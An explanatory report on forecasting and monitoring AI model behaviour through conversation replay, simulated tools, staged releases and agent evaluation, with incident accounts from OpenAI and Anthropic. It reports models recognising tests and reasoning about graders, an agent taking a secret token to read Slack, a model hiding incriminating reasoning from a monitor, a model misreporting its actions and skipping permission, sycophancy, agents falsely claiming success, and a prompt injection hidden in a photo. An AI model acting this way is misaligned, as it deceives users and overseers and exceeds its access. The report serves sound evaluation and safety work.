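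Changes in use are harder to fix. While a single model was in use, the rate of a behaviour typically varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations. They add that OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all the variation.

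Recent conversations still won't contain requests that only the new version makes possible. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, customers will ask for them in ways they never asked the old version. The GPT-5 releases involved no such change, so the study doesn't show how well replay would work after one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. A gradual rollout to real users can reveal such failures while few people are exposed to them.

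### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of some evaluations for misaligned behaviour. Replay should reduce the problem because the prefixes come from real users.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate instance of the model classify complete transcripts as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

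| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment evaluations |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary evaluations included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Most had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

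The first measure shows that replayed conversations look real, but not that the model behaves in them as it would with a customer. The other two depend on the model writing its suspicions down. But the gap between replay and ordinary evaluations is large enough to show that replay removes most of the obvious clues that the model is being tested, at least in chat.

### Replaying agents with simulated tools

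Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on the state of outside systems. Suppose the shop replays a refund request from March with a new version of its agent. The order system now lists the order as refunded, so the new agent refuses, which is correct today but would have been wrong in March. If it called `issue_refund` anyway, a live payment system would pay the customer a second time. The shop can rarely restore every outside system to its earlier state, and an untested agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

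OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model stand in for the tools. When the agent makes a tool call, this simulator writes the result that the real tool would plausibly have returned. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. The original runs came from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was the new agent. The simulator, another instance of GPT-5.4, had four aids:

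- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including a service failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where the simulator could execute commands that needed no outside access
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other runs
- read-only access to network services

To test the simulator's realism, the team showed a judge model the start of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The team had improved the prompts for both simulator and judge over eight rounds, but a stronger judge might still notice differences. In OpenAI's later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated continuation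 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop could be due to a better judge or a less realistic simulation.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs, the rates were close to those in the real runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used replay before release and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways. Replay predicted more serious misbehaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Serious misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use.

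OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison from September. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

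The difference is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour.

Evaluation awareness was also higher than in the chat study. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check would miss any suspicions a model didn't write down. Metagaming rates were almost identical in real and replayed runs. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that models tend to mention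 being tested when a tool returns an error or something unexpected happens, such as a file changing since they last read it. If so, a simulator that contradicts itself could make a replay easier to recognise.

The refund agent has only a few tools, so the shop may not need a language model to simulate them. If the shop stored the result of every tool call, ordinary code could return the order as it stood in March and record a simulated payment. The shop would then have to grade the whole run, including the simulated end state, rather than a single reply.

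### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations. It was collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 conversation prefixes from WildChat. The resulting predictions of how often each model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

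*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Because the most common behaviour occurred 10,000 times as often as the rarest, an outsider can use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to reliably detect a doubling. The replay also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

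Outsiders usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. With WildChat, errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times larger than for the rest, probably because the dataset contains mostly short chats.

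Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, ranked the 11 models that appeared in both tests in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may just be measuring general quality.

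They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nobody has checked the forecasts for other companies' models against real rates. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better because its conversations came from users of earlier OpenAI models.

### A developer checking its own forecasts

In the main study, OpenAI chose the behaviours, built the graders, made the forecasts and scored them, using conversations that outsiders can't examine. Williams and colleagues disclose that they found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured replay. The corrections reduced replay's wins over the curated prompts from eight of nine behaviours to six, and moved it from slightly ahead of the no-change forecast on average to slightly behind. Because the team found and corrected the errors after seeing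 the outcomes, it does not treat the win over the curated prompts as confirmed.

An outside team would need access to private conversations to repeat the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such an arrangement could allow independent checks of replay forecasts.

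Even OpenAI has not checked all of its forecasts. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed its replay software so much that it considered a fair test of its GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. The shop can avoid this problem by keeping the grading prompts and replay settings from each release and running them unchanged on the first few weeks of real traffic, even if it has since built better ones.

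## Releasing changes in stages and detecting loss of quality

Even a version that did well in replay may fail with real customers, so the shop should release it to only a few of them at first. It should do the same with changes that don't involve a new model. A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change to the system, and a small change can cause a large regression. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic explained six faults that had made Claude worse for some users, and it traced none of them to a newly trained model. The causes were a line in a prompt, a default setting, a rule for clearing stored reasoning, a server setting, an error in routing requests, and a rewrite that exposed a bug in a compiler (the software that turns code into instructions for a chip).

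A company that uses a supplier's model also gets the supplier's changes to it. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

Many changes do no harm. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 investigation into complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The team found that OpenAI's software had begun adding two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools. Neither the newlines nor two months of prompt edits affected performance. Since nobody can reliably identify harmful edits by reading them, the shop should put every change through the same checks.

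### The stages of a release

A cautious release has six stages, with rollback available throughout.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | The new version answers a fixed set of test cases | Whether known faults have returned | Faults for which nobody wrote a case |
| Shadow running | The new version gets copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies | Crashes, delays and wrong replies on today's traffic | How customers react to the new replies |
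| Canary release | A small share of customers gets the new version | Severe faults under real conditions | Small or rare losses of quality |
| A/B test | The shop assigns customers at random to the old or new version | Differences in whatever the shop measures | Harm that the measures leave out |
| Waiting period | The new version stays at a limited share for a fixed time | Faults that take days to appear | Faults that appear later, or only under full load |
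| Full release | Everyone gets the new version | Rare faults and problems of scale | A current comparison with the old version |
| Rollback | The shop restores the old version | Whether quality recovers, which suggests that the change was to blame | Which part of the change did the damage |

A regression suite needs many cases to detect a moderate loss of quality. Suppose the old version passes 80% of cases, the new one passes 77%, and their results differ on 10% of cases. A suite of 200 cases would detect the drop only about 25% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 870 cases.

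Shadow running resembles replay but uses current requests. It roughly doubles the model bill while it lasts, and the shop has to keep the shadow agent away from the real payment system.

In a canary release or A/B test, the shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise one conversation could switch between versions, and the shop couldn't tell which one confused the customer. The waiting period depends on the slowest fault the shop wants to catch. For example, a mistake about the 30-day return deadline might take a month to produce complaints.

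Rollback works only if the supplier still offers the old model, the shop has kept the old prompt, documents and settings, and the old version can read the records the new one has written. Rollback doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already paid.

### How many requests a comparison needs

The usual standard for a comparison is 5% significance and 80% power. There is then a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting a loss of the size the shop has in mind. The number of requests needed in each group is about

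n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 4% to 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700.

| Old and new failure rates | Requests per group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,900 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,700 |
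| 4% and 4.5% | 25,500 |
| 4% and 4.032% | 5.9 million |

These numbers apply only if the grading is perfect. With the judge model from the earlier example, which flags 80% of wrong replies and passes 95% of good ones, a rise in wrong replies from 4% to 5% raises the share of flagged replies only from 8% to 8.75%. The shop would then need about 21,000 requests per group to detect the rise.

They also assume that requests fail independently. If one customer's ten messages tend to fail together, they carry little more information than one message, and the shop needs a larger sample.

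The shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. If half of them went to the new version, the shop could detect a rise from 4% to 5% in about six weeks. A canary with 5% of traffic would take nearly eight months. In its first month it would handle 500 requests, enough to reliably detect only a rise to a little over 7%. Small canaries are good for catching severe faults while few customers are exposed, but they can easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

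Suppose a rare fault, shown in the last row of the table, affects 0.8% of requests and doubles their failure rate from 4% to 8%. The overall rate rises to only 4.032%, because the other 99.2% of requests still fail at 4%. If the shop monitors only the overall rate, it needs 5.9 million requests per group to detect the fault.

### Breaking the results down

If all the affected requests pass through one group of servers, the shop can compare that group with the rest. It would then need to distinguish 4% from 8%, which takes about 550 requests on each side. Since the affected servers handle 0.8% of traffic, the shop would collect 550 of their requests in about 69,000 overall, instead of millions.

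The shop won't know in advance which servers to examine, so it may have to test every combination of server, software version and session type. With 200 combinations and a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 1,400 affected requests, or 178,000 overall, which is still only about 3% of 5.9 million. This reduction depends on the fault being linked to a field that the shop recorded for each request.

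The Codex team trained models to find which features of a request, including the serving cluster, hardware, operating system and Codex version, predicted whether users came back. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them.

A breakdown of responses also helped OpenAI to explain why its models were mentioning goblins more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, the company compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This comparison led the company to the cause, a reward signal in training that favoured metaphors about creatures.

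The habit had grown over several releases, and at first it didn't look alarming. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. OpenAI had to suppress it in Codex with an instruction in the prompt. A team that compares each version only with the one before can accept a series of small losses in quality, so the shop should also compare new versions with a fixed older one.

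Even with a breakdown, a business with 10,000 requests a month would take about seven months to collect 69,000. It can detect rare faults with fewer requests by using exact checks for things that should never happen, such as a double payment or a Thai word in a reply to an English question. If such a fault occurs once in 1,000 requests, 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is enough to start an investigation.

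### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes in an update to GPT-4o, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

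The evaluations before release generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI considered holding back the update based on their impressions, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

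The A/B test measured how much people liked the replies, and people tend to like agreeable ones, so adding more users wouldn't have solved this problem.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, all of whom could already have been exposed to the update while the company monitored it over the following two days. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

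OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer updates to volunteers first.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

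Routing was "sticky", so if a user's request reached the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally caused the model to put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or to make obvious syntax errors in code.

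The third fault came from an attempt to repair an older one. To choose each token, the servers find the most probable candidates in a calculation spread over many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens could pick entirely the wrong ones, but only with some models and batch sizes. The bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

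Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and canary groups. The evaluations didn't detect the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

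The fault initially affected few requests, which helps explain the delay in detecting it. Anthropic hasn't published failure rates, but if misrouting doubled a failure rate of 4%, the average would barely have changed at first. Once 16% of requests were misrouted, comparing about 16,000 requests per group would have detected the difference. But misrouting had risen to that level because of a load-balancing change that nobody expected to affect quality.

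Anthropic corrected the server setting on 2 September and the routing on 4 September, though the routing fix did not reach all of its own platforms until 16 September. It reversed the token-selection change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status log, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. The company switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

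### Anthropic's three Claude Code changes

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

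On 26 March, Anthropic made a change to save time and cost: when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, the software was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up customers' usage limits faster.

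This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that hadn't might have exposed it sooner.

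On 16 April, Anthropic released a prompt line telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

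Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and to have more staff use the exact public version. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty caching code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6.

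### Which signals were right

| Change | Signal that was right | What outweighed or obscured it | Time to reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers' unease | Good evaluations and user ratings | 4 days, plus a day to complete |
| Misrouted requests | User complaints | Noisy evaluations and normal variation in complaints | 30 days, longer on some platforms |
| Wrong TPU setting | Strange characters in replies | No test for them at release | 8 days |
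| Token-selection rewrite | Faulty replies, including some that users reported | A bug that came and went | 9 to 17 days |
| Lower reasoning effort | User complaints | Internal tests showing only a slight loss | 34 days |
| Clearing of old reasoning | User complaints | Tests that missed idle sessions, and two experiments | 15 days |
| Limit on reply length | A broader evaluation after release | Weeks of tests on a narrower set | 4 days |

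Of the two companies, only OpenAI describes overruling a correct warning before launch. In Anthropic's cases, most of the warnings came from users after release, and the company had trouble interpreting them.

Users had several advantages over Anthropic's tests. Together they tried far more combinations of task, server and session than any test suite could, including sessions left idle during a break. Many also used Claude for the same work every day, so they could notice changes. Sticky routing concentrated the misrouted requests among certain users, to whom the problem was obvious even when average quality had barely changed. Staff sometimes used a different version of the product from users, as in the Claude Code case.

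Complaints are much less reliable as evidence of what went wrong. The Codex team investigated after public complaints that its main product metrics didn't reflect. It found several smaller problems rather than a single large fault, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. To make complaints more useful, the team linked each one to the hardware and software that had handled the conversation. It was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

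Complaints also depend on someone watching the work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who says that people can correct a weaker model as they work with it, but in an automated process the problem may not show up until several tasks later.

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the internal details. InfoQ mentions one partly independent source, an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. This fits Anthropic's explanation, which doesn't confirm all her claims. Some users suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning mainly to save money.

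The three cases also can't show how often staged releases succeed. A company has little reason to publish a long explanation when a canary release catches a fault after ten minutes, so published cases mostly describe failures of the earlier checks.

### Whether the promised remedies worked

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of how the model behaved. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but had got worse at reporting honestly what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the concerns arose in internal testing.

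This is good evidence that OpenAI now lets behaviour problems stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would prevent a repeat of its 2025 mistake, when the numbers were favourable and only a few testers' impressions suggested a problem. Dishonesty about completed actions is also easier to define and test for than a personality that feels slightly wrong.

Anthropic's remedies from 2025 seem to have helped with the kind of fault that prompted them. Anthropic says that in the 2026 investigation it could immediately confirm that the servers running its models were unaffected. But the new faults were in Claude Code's settings and software, and the company's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

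The remedies promised in April 2026 are harder to judge, because the public sees nothing when a waiting period catches a fault. Even the reversal of the prompt line is in some doubt, because InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found the instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. After a rollback, an operator can check that the old version is in use by looking at the prompt version logged with each request.

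## Checking an agent's actions across a whole task

The refund assistant can fail only by giving a wrong reply, but the refund agent can fail in three ways. It can tell the customer something false, leave the shop's records in the wrong state, or take an unacceptable action while reaching a good result. Suppose a customer asks for a £40 refund for a lamp that arrived broken, and the policy entitles her to it.

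| What happens | Final message | End state | Path | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a refund, but the ledger shows no payment | Wrong | Wrong | Incomplete | Comparing the end state |
| The agent opens another customer's record, then refunds the right £40 | Right | Right | Unacceptable | Rules over the trace |
| The agent misjudges the photo of the lamp and refuses the claim | Wrong | Wrong | Poor judgement | Grading of steps |
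| The agent pays, but would refuse the same request on another try | Right | Right | Acceptable | Repeated trials |

### False reports of success

The failure in the first row is common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. About 22% of runs on those tasks failed, so roughly one run in ten ended with a false report. The share of failed runs that ended with a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

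Judge models were poor at spotting these runs. Advani tried five of them with several prompts, and none had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier trained on word patterns did much better. Staff who reviewed the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the runs flagged by the classifier would be false alarms, and it did worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

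The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better. But the shop can look up whether it paid a customer instead of inferring it from a transcript.

### Comparing the end state

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark around this kind of lookup. Each task has a small database and a simulated customer, whose instructions allow only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct version and checks that the agent's replies contain the required facts. The score is

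r = r_action × r_output

where both terms are 0 or 1, so the agent has to get both right. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes only if that return is the sole change to the database, with the money going to the right card, and if its replies include two amounts she asked about. It can look up whatever it likes and word its replies in any way.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to 507 business tasks, with several checks for each. A run passes only if it meets every condition, including those about what must not change. For example, an agent fails if it issues the right refund but also alters an unrelated customer's order.

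Real requests don't come with a correct database to compare against. The shop can instead write conditions that should hold after any refund:

- The total refunded on the order is no more than the customer paid.
- The money went to the account that paid for the order.
- The order record and the payment record agree.
- The run changed no order that the customer hadn't asked about.

The last condition requires the shop to label each change with the run that made it, since staff and other agents change the same database. Even then, a refund for a lamp that the customer broke herself could meet all four conditions. Staff could catch that refund only when they review the monthly sample of runs against the policy.

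Comparing end states also can't show that the agent opened another customer's record, because reading a record doesn't change it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their scoring. An agent can still pass if it returns an item without getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

### Checking the path

The shop can check for these violations by running automated rules on the trace. For example, every record the agent opens must belong to the logged-in customer, the policy check must come before `issue_refund`, and the customer must confirm the amount before the payment. The rules shouldn't prescribe an exact sequence of calls, because good runs vary. When Li and colleagues built their benchmark, they removed tasks whose checks depended on which tool calls an agent made.

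Some violations are harder to express in code because they depend on what the agent said. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) compares an agent's actions and statements with the evidence in four ways.

| Comparison | Example of a violation by the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Actions with the policy | It pays before the customer confirms |
| Statements about the policy with the policy | It says that sale items are never refundable, though they are |
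| Statements about its actions with its tool calls | It says it has sent a returns label, but never called the tool |
| Statements about data with tool results | It quotes a price of £60 when the order system returned £40 |

They also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. On τ-bench, 27–78% of the runs counted as successes broke at least one of these six conditions, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when violations counted as failures, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%.

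In many of these runs, the agent's error was in a message rather than in the path it took. In the airline tasks, more than half of Mistral's violations were false statements about data or policy, while GPT-5's most common violations were actions that broke policy. The count also gives a misquoted price the same weight as an unauthorised refund. GPT-5 was also the judge. People checked all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed about 94%, so most of its flags were right, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

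Other steps need judgement, such as whether the photo shows a broken lamp. A judge model or an employee can grade them one at a time, but false alarms build up over a run. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good steps would flag about 18% of flawless 20-step runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). The shop can reduce false alarms by grading only the steps that matter most, such as the decision to pay or refuse.

### How errors build up over a long task

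The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own mistakes. If each step is right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability when 1% of steps go wrong, and when the agent or a check repairs half of those errors.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
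| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |

To succeed in 99% of 20-step runs, the agent could make only about one unrepaired error in 2,000 steps.

Real runs differ from this model because agents recover from some mistakes. If an agent mistypes an order number and the lookup fails, it can try again. It is less likely to recover if the mistyped number belongs to another real order, because the lookup succeeds. A check that corrects half of all errors may therefore correct the half that were easiest to notice and miss most of the serious ones.

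Errors can also share a cause. An agent that picks the wrong order at step 3 may then check the wrong delivery date, calculate the wrong amount and write the wrong message. If 1% of steps are wrong on average but errors always come in groups of four within a run, only 5% of 20-step runs contain an error, compared with 18% if errors were independent. A shared cause can also affect many runs. If the agent misreads a clause about furniture, it will probably make the same mistake on every sofa, and asking the same model to check its work may not help.

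*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of a bad early decision may become visible only many steps later. It also cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which giving an agent a poorly specified plan was worse than giving it no plan. The error rate may also rise during a run if early instructions drop out of the model's context.

For these reasons, the shop shouldn't estimate the success rate of a 50-step task by multiplying the success rates of single steps. It should measure whole runs and report the success rate separately for short and long ones. Comparing those rates won't isolate the effect of length, because requests that take 50 steps are usually harder to begin with.

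### Succeeding on every attempt

One successful run doesn't show that the agent will handle the same request correctly next time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 18 of 20 trials of one request. Its pass^1 is 90%, but its pass^5 is C(18, 5) / C(20, 5), or 55%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so here pass@5 is 100%. That measure suits a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep the one that works. The shop can't send a customer five refunds and keep the right one.

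Agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. One might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the others, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second about 6%. The shop could send the first agent only the requests it handles well and give the rest to staff, but it couldn't predict which requests the second would fail.

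Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times with each model.

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of the tasks (0.665²⁰). Its actual score means there were many tasks it almost always got right. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, but it was far less consistent. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so a demonstration of only its best attempts would be very misleading.

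*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models were still inconsistent between runs and sensitive to rewording.

The shop can run repeated trials only against a simulated payment system, resetting it to the same state each time. In Li and colleagues' tests, the simulated customers were cooperative and had fixed goals. Real customers change their minds and leave out details, so the shop should expect more variation than such tests show. It also has to choose *k* to match the decision, using pass^1 to estimate the chance that one customer gets the right result and pass^20 to estimate the chance that 20 customers with the same request all do.

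### Kinds of failure within one agent

When a run fails, the right repair depends on what went wrong. Wang and colleagues divide failures within a single agent into four classes. Failures between agents are a separate group.

| Class | What goes wrong | Refund example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model generates something that conflicts with the facts, logic or the task | It decides that 35 days is within a 30-day limit | Calculate the deadline in code |
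| Action | A tool call fails or does the wrong thing | It puts the price in pence where the tool expects pounds | Make the tool reject implausible amounts |
| Memory | The agent loses information or retrieves the wrong information | It forgets that the customer asked for store credit | Keep key facts in a fixed record |
| Security | The agent breaks access or identity rules | A message hidden in a photo persuades it to open another account | Limit the tools to the logged-in customer's records |

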